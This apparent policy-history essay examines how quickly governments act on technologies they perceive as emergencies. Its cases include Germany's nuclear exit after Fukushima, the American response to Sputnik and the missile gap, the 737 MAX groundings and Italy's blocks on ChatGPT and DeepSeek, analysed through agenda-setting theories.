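# How Quickly States Act on Technology They Perceive as an Emergency

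## What counts as fast action, and how it is measured

Governments usually take years to act on a new technology. Officials gather evidence, consult the industry, draft rules and defend them in court, and by then the technology has often changed. A few times, though, a government has shut down plants or launched a huge development programme within months or even days of an alarm. These exceptions are the nearest thing to evidence about how soon a state might act if its leaders came to see artificial intelligence (AI) as an emergency, and whether it would restrict the technology or speed up its development.

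The exceptions are hard to compare because the governments were quick at different things, which the word "fast" obscures. One government may raise the alarm within hours but need a year to pass a law, while another may take only a week to pass a law that changes nothing for a decade.

A *perceived emergency* is a situation that decision-makers treat as an urgent threat justifying unusual measures, whether or not the threat is real. States may respond with *restraint*, which means slowing, limiting, testing or banning a technology, or with *acceleration*, which means speeding up its development or use. Either can be quick. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) be deployed within 30 days of their public release. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow interprets this rule as a sign of a wider worry that democracies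 are too slow for AI.

*Nationalization* here means the state taking ownership of a company or an industry. A government can badly hurt a company without taking ownership of it. Germany forced its nuclear plants to close, but its Federal Constitutional Court held in the *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* that the closures were not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything.

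### Three intervals

Response times are easier to compare when divided into three parts. *Recognition* runs from the first credible warning to the official alarm, when the government starts treating the matter as urgent. *Decision* runs from the alarm to a binding act, such as an order, law or contract. *Execution* runs from that act to its effect, such as a reactor shutting down or a vaccine reaching patients.

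The sum of the three can mislead. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, is famous for its speed, but it started slowly. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states decided quickly, concluding conventions on nuclear accidents within months, but this doesn't show how soon the conventions changed anything.

All the boundaries take some judgment to draw, and the first credible warning takes the most, because somebody has nearly always warned earlier.

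### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany decided to phase out nuclear power about a decade before the Fukushima accident. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to limit reactor lifetimes to 32 years, and in 2002 the agreement became law. Each plant could produce only a set amount of electricity before closing. There was no fixed end date, but the last plant would in theory have closed in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). In December 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lifetimes of seven older reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14.

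On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactor cores melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The dates of the German response come mainly from the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* and from court cases about the shutdown orders.

| Step | Date | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Environment Ministry sets up a crisis unit | 11 March 2011 | 0 |
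| Federal government and five states decide on a safety review | 14 March 2011 | 3 |
| Baden-Württemberg orders two reactors shut | 16 March 2011 | 5 |
| Hesse orders the two Biblis reactors shut | 18 March 2011 | 7 |
| Ethics commission recommends an exit within a decade | 30 May 2011 | 80 |
| Parliament passes the exit law | 30 June 2011 | 111 |
| Law takes effect and eight reactors lose their operating licences | 6 August 2011 | 148 |
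| Last three reactors close | 15 April 2023 | 4,418 |

Recognition took less than a day, since the crisis unit existed on the day of the accident. By 15 March the government had suspended the lifetime extension and decided to take the seven oldest reactors off the grid, both for three months. The decision interval is five to seven days if the shutdown orders count as the binding act, and 111 days if only the law does. The orders were carried out almost immediately. The utility EnBW took the two reactors named in Baden-Württemberg's order offline on 16 and 17 March, within a day of the state's letter. Carrying out the law took 11 years and eight months from the day it came into force.

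The shutdown orders are the clearest case of fast action, and they were also unlawful. Lang and Lang (2016) report in *EnBW* that a regional court in Bonn found the state ministry had adopted a decision made by others instead of using its own discretion. The court also found that a reassessment of risk after Fukushima, together with the age of the plants, did not show the specific possibility of damage that might have justified a shutdown. EnBW still lost its €261 million claim because it had never challenged the order. A lawsuit would have suspended the order, so the reactors could have kept running in the meantime.

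The utility RWE did sue over the Biblis reactors, and World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reports that an administrative court in Hesse ruled that order illegal too. Germany's Federal Administrative Court later dismissed the state's appeal. Power Magazine reports that the state could not give the judges a convincing reason for not hearing RWE before issuing the order. So the shutdowns were fast partly because the state skipped this step and partly because the companies obeyed. EnBW's obedience is perhaps less surprising because public bodies in Baden-Württemberg owned the company.

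The exit law is a less obvious case of fast action. The decision to end an industry took 111 days, but the same coalition had extended reactor lifetimes in under 100 days without an emergency. *After Fukushima*, by BASE (the federal office for nuclear waste safety), recounts that the coalition presented its extension plan in September 2010, and the act dates from 8 December. The comparison is rough, because the coalition had been preparing that plan since the 2009 election and two expert commissions took up much of the spring of 2011. Still, the alarm seems to have changed the direction of German legislation more than its pace.

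Germany reversed its policy so quickly that it owed some nuclear plant operators money. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its 2016 ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, the court upheld most of the law but found it unconstitutional in part. Lawmakers had made no provision for operators who had invested in their plants during the 98 days between the extension act and the shutdown notice of 16 March, trusting a promise the legislature had just made.

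The last closure took 12 years, nearly all of it planned. The law staggered the closures up to the end of 2022, and the final three reactors ran about three and a half months past that deadline because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as DW's *German politicians split as last nuclear plants close* (2023) explains. Whether the emergency hastened the final closure depends on the baseline. Under the 2010 extension, adding 14 years to the old target of 2022 gives a final closure around 2036, so the emergency brought it forward by well over a decade. Compared with the 2002 law, the emergency hardly changed the final date, though it closed eight reactors at once and replaced flexible quotas with fixed deadlines.

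The choice of starting point affects the measured speed even more. DW notes that Germany's first nuclear exit law took effect 16 years to the day after Chernobyl. The country closed its last reactor almost 37 years after Chernobyl and 48 years after 1975, when 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl. Clean Energy Wire cites this longer history to reject the common view that the exit was a panicked decision.

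How quickly Germany recognized the emergency depends on what counts as the warning. Fukushima taught the German authorities little about their own reactors. In May 2011 the government's Reactor Safety Commission found that German reactors appeared better prepared than the Japanese plant for power failures and flooding. The ethics commission concluded that the risks might not have changed, although people's perception of them had. The Constitutional Court agreed, and ruled that lawmakers could act on a change in public awareness alone. Recognition was very slow if the warning was information about what a reactor can do, which had arrived by 1986 at the latest, but immediate if the warning was the event that changed minds in the government. The Baden-Württemberg election on 27 March probably helped speed the government's response, since Merkel's party was defending 58 years in power there against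 the Greens, a contest it lost.

### The cases nobody collects

Germany's exit from nuclear power became a standard example because it was dramatic, but every other country with reactors received the same warning on the same day. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017) reviewed policy country by country over about six years and found that some Western European governments had clearly changed course, while most countries with nuclear power had not changed their policies. China and South Korea kept very ambitious building plans. Even Japan kept nuclear power, though it lowered its target share of electricity from the 30–50% set in 2010 to 20–22%. The Council on Foreign Relations, drawing on the same review, observes that governments largely kept to the policies they had already chosen.

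The wider record suggests that a reactor accident abroad usually leads to safety reviews, extra costs and some delay. Germany, which closed old plants within a week, appears to be an exception.

Studying only famous cases can make governments seem faster than they usually are. In an invented example, experts raise 100 alarms about new technologies. Governments act on five within a month and on 15 after about ten years, and never act on the other 80. If the five fast cases are the famous ones, an author who collects only those will correctly find that their typical response time was under a month. But the chance that a new alarm leads to action within a month is 5%. The 80 alarms without a response have no response time to average, so they tend to be overlooked. Statisticians call such cases censored and keep them in the calculation as "no action so far".

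Collections of slow cases can be just as lopsided. The European Environment Agency published two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013, on hazards to health and the environment. The first contained only cases in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they found suitable.

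In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for that opposite error. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Four met the definition: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight.

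Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count does not fully support this. The 88 cases came largely from a handful of writers who object to over-regulation, so the result shows how many of those complaints hold up, not how often governments react to dangers that do not exist. Counting a case as a false alarm also requires proof of harmlessness, which is hard to obtain, and many doubtful cases will never be settled either way. The German shutdown would not count as a false alarm by this test, because the reactors did carry some risk.

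Their sorting is also useful because one category holds alarms on which regulators never acted, such as the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Inaction was the right response in those two cases, so scoring every ignored alarm as a failure would misclassify them.

A fair comparison would therefore start with warnings and follow each one forward, whatever the outcome. It would include slow cases, to establish the ordinary pace, and alarms that officials ignored, wisely or not. It would also include false alarms that officials acted on, because a government that reacts quickly to every warning will look excellent if only real disasters are counted. No such data set exists for technology emergencies, as far as the literature here shows, so the famous cases can show what is possible but not how likely it is.

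### How far analogies reach

Comparisons with AI add a further difficulty because people choose them for many reasons. Hatz (2025) mentions comparisons ranging from fire and the human brain to climate change, the splitting of the atom and a first meeting with aliens. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the most direct attempt to test such comparisons. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Choosing cases this way is sensible for examining a debate, but it does not produce a representative sample of technologies.

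Each comparison with AI is imperfect. Nuclear weapons depend on fissile material, test explosions and missiles, all of which inspectors can track, whereas the end products of AI development are code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Encryption is closer to AI in that respect, and American export controls probably slowed its spread but didn't keep it from determined users. The early Internet posed no obvious danger to human life. Genetic engineers managed a voluntary pause in the 1970s, but they were a small community that broadly agreed on the risks, whereas AI researchers disagree about them.

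Vermeer concludes that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them". Nuclear governance offers the better lessons if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and tied to hardware that governments can monitor, while genetic engineering offers better ones if AI turns out to be dangerous and cheap to build.

The report compares ways of governing a technology and does not measure response times, but its dates allow a rough calculation. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, and within about a year its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all fissionable material under a public commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, 12 years after the bombs were used, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, 23 years after. So the domestic response was quick, while the international model that people most often propose for dangerous AI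 was slow to arrive.

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but developers, including many who had signed it, promptly ignored it. Vermeer suggests that the outcome might differ if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk and people agreed on how to address it. One of his own examples comes close to testing this idea. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, created against his country's rules, and prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on such work. Other leading scientists objected that a moratorium would not help, and neither the American national academies nor the World Health Organization strictly recommended one.

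## How an event comes to be treated as an emergency

A reactor accident in Japan led Germany to close nuclear plants within a week, but the birth of gene-edited babies led to no moratorium. Political scientists have four influential accounts of why some events prompt government action and others don't. The accounts overlap but differ on what has to be in place before the event.

### Windows and shocks

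John Kingdon, an American political scientist, based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. The book describes three streams of activity that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because a statistic worsens, a disaster strikes or an existing programme goes wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Most fail because they are impractical, too expensive or unacceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and the national mood.

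A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Somebody still has to join the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his remark that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The proposal therefore tends to be older than the problem it solves. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can think through the options from scratch. They add that many windows open but most close unused. Writers on AI have described the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a policy window.

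Kingdon designed the framework for situations in which, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis put it, there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Policy entrepreneurs can use that ambiguity to describe the problem so that their own proposal looks like the answer.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a *focusing event* as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, with the harm concentrated in one place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and established interests have no time to prepare an explanation. They have to defend themselves while their critics gain a vivid symbol and new supporters.

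Birkland compared the attention Congress gave to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The response depended heavily on who was organized to use the event. Environmental groups were ready to press for new policy after an oil spill, but no comparable movement did so after hurricanes, which did far more damage. The later encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

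### Attention and budgets

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of *punctuated equilibrium* holds that policy barely moves for years and then jumps. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) calls such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it and a simple, favourable image protects it. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents linked reactors to danger and environmental damage.

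Congress and the president can attend to only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers join in who usually want change, the press covers the quarrel, and the coverage draws in more newcomers. This can happen without anyone's values changing. A politician who always cared about both cheap electricity and safety may start to focus on safety, and can then reverse a position almost overnight. American crime policy is one example used to illustrate this theory. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all rose together while riots broke out in many cities. The research could not establish which of the three came first. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

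They also tested the theory on budgets. If a government adjusted smoothly to changing circumstances, its yearly budget changes should roughly follow a bell curve. They plotted the yearly percentage changes, adjusted for inflation, in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, the plot had a taller, thinner peak of tiny changes, fewer moderate changes, and many more very large ones. The data included about 3,400 yearly changes. If these had followed a bell curve, the chance of even one lying more than four standard deviations from the average would have been roughly one in five.

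A single budget can contain both small and large changes. In the Danish budget of 1985–86, the median change was 1.4%, but energy and environment lost more than 20% and the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13% (Breunig 2006). In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues later found the same general pattern in the budgets of several European and North American countries.

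The pattern is what we would expect if governments ignored most signals and then caught up all at once, but it doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Wars and changes of government also produce large jumps, and a tiny programme can double without the cabinet noticing. Better evidence comes from comparing stages of policymaking. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that institutional friction rises at later stages in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A parliament can hold a hearing on a new danger much more easily than rewrite a budget, which is consistent with governments raising alarms quickly but passing laws slowly.

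Large changes can also be gradual. Segal and Baumgartner found that almost 65% of budget changes belonged to series lasting four years or more. An emergency may therefore show up in spending as the start of a long increase.

### Talking a threat into being

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School of international relations used the term *securitization* to mean describing an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside normal politics. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an issue may at first lie outside politics altogether. It becomes political when the government debates it under the ordinary rules, and a security issue when somebody frames it as an urgent, existential threat that those rules cannot handle.

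Suppose a general tells parliament that an enemy weapon will destroy the nation unless it lifts the legal limits on military spending this week. The general is the speaker, the nation is the threatened object, parliament is the audience and lifting the limits is the extraordinary measure. If parliament is not persuaded, the general has made a securitizing move but has not securitized the weapon. The Copenhagen School considers success more likely when the speaker has authority, when the threat resembles things people already fear, and when the speech describes a point of no return and a way out. Its members deliberately do not ask whether the threat is real.

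Stritzel (2007) regarded securitization theory as unfinished, and scholars still disagree about how exceptional the measures have to be. Securitization is common if ordinary legislation passed in a hurry is enough, but rare if a government has to break its own rules.

The four accounts lead to different forecasts when a disaster or a ready proposal is missing. Kingdon would expect a shock without a ready proposal to fade, and any response to resemble what specialists had already drafted. Birkland would expect a sudden disaster to draw attention anyway, especially where organized groups can exploit it. Baumgartner and Jones's account doesn't require a disaster, because small events can add up until one sets off a major change. For the Copenhagen School, a speaker whom the audience believes may be enough, even if nothing has happened.

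### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The 84-kilogram sphere transmitted a radio signal that amateurs around the world could pick up. The American government had expected the launch, as both countries had announced in the summer of 1955 that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running through 1957 and 1958.

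President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had chosen not to race to launch a satellite. It assigned the work to Vanguard, a Navy research project, and told the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun not to put anything into orbit. In September 1956, a year before Sputnik, that team flew a rocket that could probably have launched a small satellite if its final stage had been live.

One reason for Eisenhower's calm, which he could not give in public, was that he wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and nobody knew whether states would tolerate foreign satellites overhead. At a White House meeting on 8 October, Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, suggested that the Soviets might have helped the United States by establishing the freedom of space. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". His chief of staff,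 Sherman Adams, spoke dismissively of an "outer space basketball game".

Eisenhower's opponents turned the satellite into a crisis, with help from the press and some scientists. On 17 October George Reedy, an aide to the Senate Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson, wrote to him that the issue could unite their party and "elect you President". Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told a television audience that the country had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor. *Life* magazine ran an article called "Arguing the Case for Being Panicky". Even the Soviet leadership seems to have needed prompting to treat the launch as major news. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave it a modest notice on 5 October and filled the front page with it only the next day, after the foreign reaction came in.

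| Step | Date | Days after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower plays down the satellite | 9 October 1957 | 5 |
| Soviet Union launches Sputnik 2, with a dog aboard | 3 November 1957 | 30 |
| Eisenhower addresses the nation and names a science adviser | 7 November 1957 | 34 |
| Johnson opens Senate hearings | 25 November 1957 | 52 |
| Vanguard explodes on the launch pad | 6 December 1957 | 63 |
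| Army launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite | 31 January 1958 | 119 |
| Defense Department sets up ARPA, a research agency for advanced projects | 7 February 1958 | 126 |
| Eisenhower signs the act creating NASA, the civilian space agency | 29 July 1958 | 298 |
| Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 333 |

If the address of 7 November counts as the official alarm, recognition took 34 days from the launch, or more than two years from the announcements of 1955. The decision then took another 92 days for ARPA, 264 for NASA and 299 for the education act. ARPA came first partly because the defense secretary could create it by directive, while the other two required an act of Congress.

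Kingdon's account fits the laws well. Congress built NASA around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had existed since 1915 and already had laboratories and about 8,000 staff. The education act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages, fits even better. Supporters of federal money for schools had been losing for years, most recently in July 1957, when the House of Representatives killed a school construction bill. That August, a House subcommittee was already holding hearings on student aid. After the Soviet satellite launch, Stewart McClure, clerk of the responsible Senate committee, proposed tying education to defense. The launch made an old proposal much harder to vote against, even though it revealed nothing new about American schools.

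Sputnik only partly fits the idea of a focusing event. It was sudden and unprecedented, and the public heard of it when most politicians did, but it harmed nobody. The alarm also took two months to build. The second satellite weighed half a ton, which suggested that its rocket could carry a warhead, and then the American Vanguard rocket blew up in front of television cameras. This looks more like Baumgartner and Jones's sandpile, in which small additions accumulate until the pile slides, than a reaction to a single event.

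Securitization explains the speeches better than the outcome. Many speakers described an emergency and Congress was receptive, but it held hearings, amended bills and voted as usual. The most drastic proposals came from the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts who gave Eisenhower a secret report on 7 November. They recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the proposals, and continued to do so after the report's contents leaked in December. His critics got new agencies and an education law with "defense" in its name, but the government did not treat the situation as an emergency on the scale they had described.

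Accounts still differ on how much Sputnik frightened ordinary Americans. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) that later writers exaggerated the panic. If he is right, the alarm that mattered was mainly in Washington and the press. That would fit the Copenhagen School's theory, in which the audience that has to be convinced is the one that can approve the emergency measure.

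### The missile gap

The rocket that carried Sputnik worried military planners more than the satellite did. In December 1957 an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have up to 10 prototype intercontinental missiles by mid-1959 and as many as 500 a few years later. These figures were for what Soviet industry could build if it tried hard, but in public debate people treated them as a forecast of what the Soviets would have. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in August 1958 that they would have 500 of these missiles in 1960 against 30 American ones, and 2,000 against 130 by 1963. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, made the same charge, and John F. Kennedy repeated it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

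Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the country since 1956 without finding any large missile deployment, but they had covered only part of it, and he would not reveal what the planes had photographed. The flights ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August a reconnaissance satellite returned film for the first time, and analysts could soon count launch sites across far more of the country.

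In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap in the Soviets' favour. The United States was ahead. An intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and later evidence suggests that only about four were operational.

By then the United States had been building up its missile forces for nearly four years. Eisenhower's government had agreed to place 60 medium-range missiles in Britain and 45 in Italy and Turkey, and had sped up work on Polaris, the submarine-launched missile, which first went on patrol in November 1960. The correction did not slow the buildup. In March 1961, weeks after McNamara's briefing, Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. By 1967 the United States had 1,054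 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

It is hard to say how many of these programmes the false alarm produced. The Air Force had wanted a large missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union did eventually build one. Still, the programmes outlived the claim, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's account that new arrangements made during a burst of attention stay in place after attention moves on.

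The missile gap alarm rested on estimates rather than a disaster, and the people who knew most could not discuss their evidence. Alsop and Symington had enough authority for a worried audience to believe them, and that audience could not check their claims. Of the two American alarms, this one comes closer to pure securitization, although Congress used ordinary budgets here too.

### What makes alarm likely

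There is good evidence that visibility helps an event come to be treated as an emergency, because two Soviet launches in 1957 came close to an experiment on the question. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August and announced the success on the 26th. Less than six weeks later, the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. The satellite caused the uproar, even though the missile was the real military threat. Visibility mattered partly because it provided proof, since some Americans had doubted the missile claim but anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. (Most people who thought they saw the satellite were looking at the much larger rocket stage that followed it.) The missile gap shows that alarm can also spread without anything to see, though perhaps only because Sputnik had prepared the public.

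The evidence that a named rival matters is weaker. Congress passed aid to education as a defense measure after rejecting earlier education bills, but the bills also differed in content, since the act paid for loans and science teaching rather than school buildings. No foreign rival prompted the American crime act of 1968 or Germany's reactor shutdowns of 2011. A rival can increase a government's alarm but is not necessary for it.

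An event is more readily treated as an emergency when its cause is clear, because people then know whom to blame and what to change. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, the public had a ship, a captain and a company to be angry with. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act less than 17 months after the spill. Birkland found much weaker pressure for new policy after hurricanes, which nobody causes. But oil spills also have organized opponents, so his comparison can't separate the effect of having a culprit from the effect of lobbying. A known cause is also not enough by itself, since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor had one but produced no treaty.

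An advocate with a ready proposal looks like the strongest explanation for why an event comes to be treated as an emergency. Before both Sputnik and the Exxon Valdez, there were already bills or agencies that the later responses built on. By contrast, the birth of gene-edited babies was shocking and the person responsible was known, but leading scientists disagreed about the remedy. However, large governments have proposals for almost everything, so a historian can find an earlier suggestion for any law that passes.

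### The charge of hindsight

All four accounts can fit any outcome, so they give little help in predicting whether the next alarm will lead to action. Analysts usually identify a policy window because a policy passed, and they call something a focusing event because people focused on it. If nothing happens, they can say that the politics were unfavourable or the audience unconvinced.

Evidence could disprove some parts of the theories, though. Birkland's definition depends mostly on traits that researchers can record on the day of the event, such as suddenness and rarity, so they can list every event that qualifies and count how many changed policy. Baumgartner and Jones derived the shape of the budget distribution from their theory, and the shape would have been different if budgets had adjusted smoothly. Their theory predicts how often large jumps occur, but not which alarm will set one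 off. Baumgartner and colleagues treat budgeting as partly random, and think it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace the exact causes of every change.

The reaction to Sputnik was also less surprising than it can seem. In 1946 RAND, then a project of the Douglas Aircraft Company, studied the design of a satellite and predicted that launching one would have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, attached a note to the government's own satellite plan, warning that letting the Soviets go first would have serious consequences and calling it a race "we cannot afford to lose". Both forecasts relied on what was already known, chiefly that everyone would notice a satellite and see it as a sign of scientific strength. That gave no basis for predicting that Vanguard would explode or that Congress would respond with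 student loans. Eisenhower approved the plan with Rockefeller's warning attached, but he was still calm when Sputnik went up two years later.

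## The legal powers and prepared plans that make quick action possible

Many of the fastest government responses to technology require only a decision, because officials already have the legal authority, the staff and often the money to act. The creation of ARPA after Sputnik, for example, took only a directive. The simplest cases are those in which a regulator stops a single product.

### Grounding an aircraft

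On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another nearly new MAX 8, flown by Lion Air, had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189. China's aviation regulator was the first to ground the model, within 20 hours of the Ethiopian crash, according to Zhou and Lu in *China's 'zero tolerance' attitude*. It gave Chinese airlines until 6pm on 11 March to stop flying the plane, which was scheduled for 355 domestic flights that day (Sito and Lee, 2019, *Aviation regulators of China, elsewhere ordered Boeing's 737 MAX 8 to stop flying*).

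The Chinese regulator knew very little about the cause of the crashes when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes its reasons: both planes were newly delivered and had crashed during takeoff, and its policy was zero tolerance of safety hazards. The regulator did not need a new power to ground the planes because Chinese law gives it general supervision of civil aviation.

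The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, has a more specific power. Its head may issue an order with immediate effect after determining that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. No court or legislature has to approve the order first, though anyone with a substantial interest in it has 60 days to ask an appeals court to review it. The FAA still waited until 13 March to ground the plane. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) recounts that the agency reaffirmed the plane was safe while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it.

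A government watchdog later examined the delay in grounding the 737 Max. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, emphasizes that engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had wanted to ground the plane at once. One engineer's unfinished draft put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* gives a more favorable account of the same findings. The FAA received raw flight data on 11 March but could not properly compare them with the Lion Air data, and some early information pointed away from MCAS, the flight-control software linked to the first crash. According to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking then showed enough similarity between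 the two crashes to justify the grounding order.

The Chinese and American regulators had similar powers but required different amounts of evidence. Acting early was also easier for China because the ban affected only 97 planes, about 3% of the country's fleet, and the FAA was chiefly responsible for overseeing Boeing. Goh reports that China's regulator had traditionally followed the FAA but had grown more confident, and that Beijing was eager to develop its own airliners. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, and the regulator denied trying to undermine the United States.

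The American response looks much slower if the Lion Air crash counts as the first warning, because the FAA didn't ground the MAX until 135 days later. The agency had told pilots how to handle the suspected fault but let the plane keep flying. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had the power to act but no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. HSToday reports that the watchdog's first recommendation was that the agency document how it makes such decisions.

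Both regulators took far longer to let the plane return than to ground it, because Boeing now had to show that the plane was safe. The FAA (2020) lifted its ban after 616 days, but airlines had to make the required design changes and give pilots new training before flying the plane again. China approved the design changes in December 2021 but also required full retraining of pilots and clear conclusions from both crash investigations (Yicai Global, *China Issues Boeing 737 Max With Airworthiness Directive*). No Chinese airline carried passengers on the MAX again until January 2023 (Shine, *Boeing 737 MAX makes first passenger flight in China since March 2019*).

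### Blocking a chatbot

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT under an existing privacy law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities limit or ban data processing. On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some users' data. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. An internal rule allowed him to act before the board met, and the board ratified the order on 8 April.

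The leak triggered the order, but the order also covered other problems. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision on the case, also mentions ChatGPT's false statements about people and its lack of any age check.

OpenAI asked for a meeting within days. On 11 April the Garante set out nine requirements in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them before the block would end, including explaining how it used personal data for training, letting people object, and asking users their age. The other two were a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

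The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot millions of people downloaded within days in January 2025. On 28 January the authority asked the company where it stored personal data and how it trained its system. The request, Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), set a 20-day deadline. DeepSeek replied almost at once that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The Garante used the same GDPR power to block the service on 30 January. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites storage of data in China and an inadequate privacy policy, among other breaches, and sets no conditions for restoring the service.

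| Order | Trigger | Days to order | Terms of return | Days until return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 737 MAX | Second crash | 1 | Design changes, pilot retraining, clear crash findings | 1,404 |
| United States, 737 MAX | Second crash | 3 | Design changes, pilot training | 616 |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Data leak | 10 | Seven measures on privacy and age | 29 |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Sudden popularity and an inadequate reply | 2, from the first questions | None set | Still blocked in March 2026 |

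A block on software is harder to enforce than an order grounding aircraft. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the app was no longer in Italian app stores but still worked for people who had already installed it, and that the website remained available. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy, which may overstate the block's effect.

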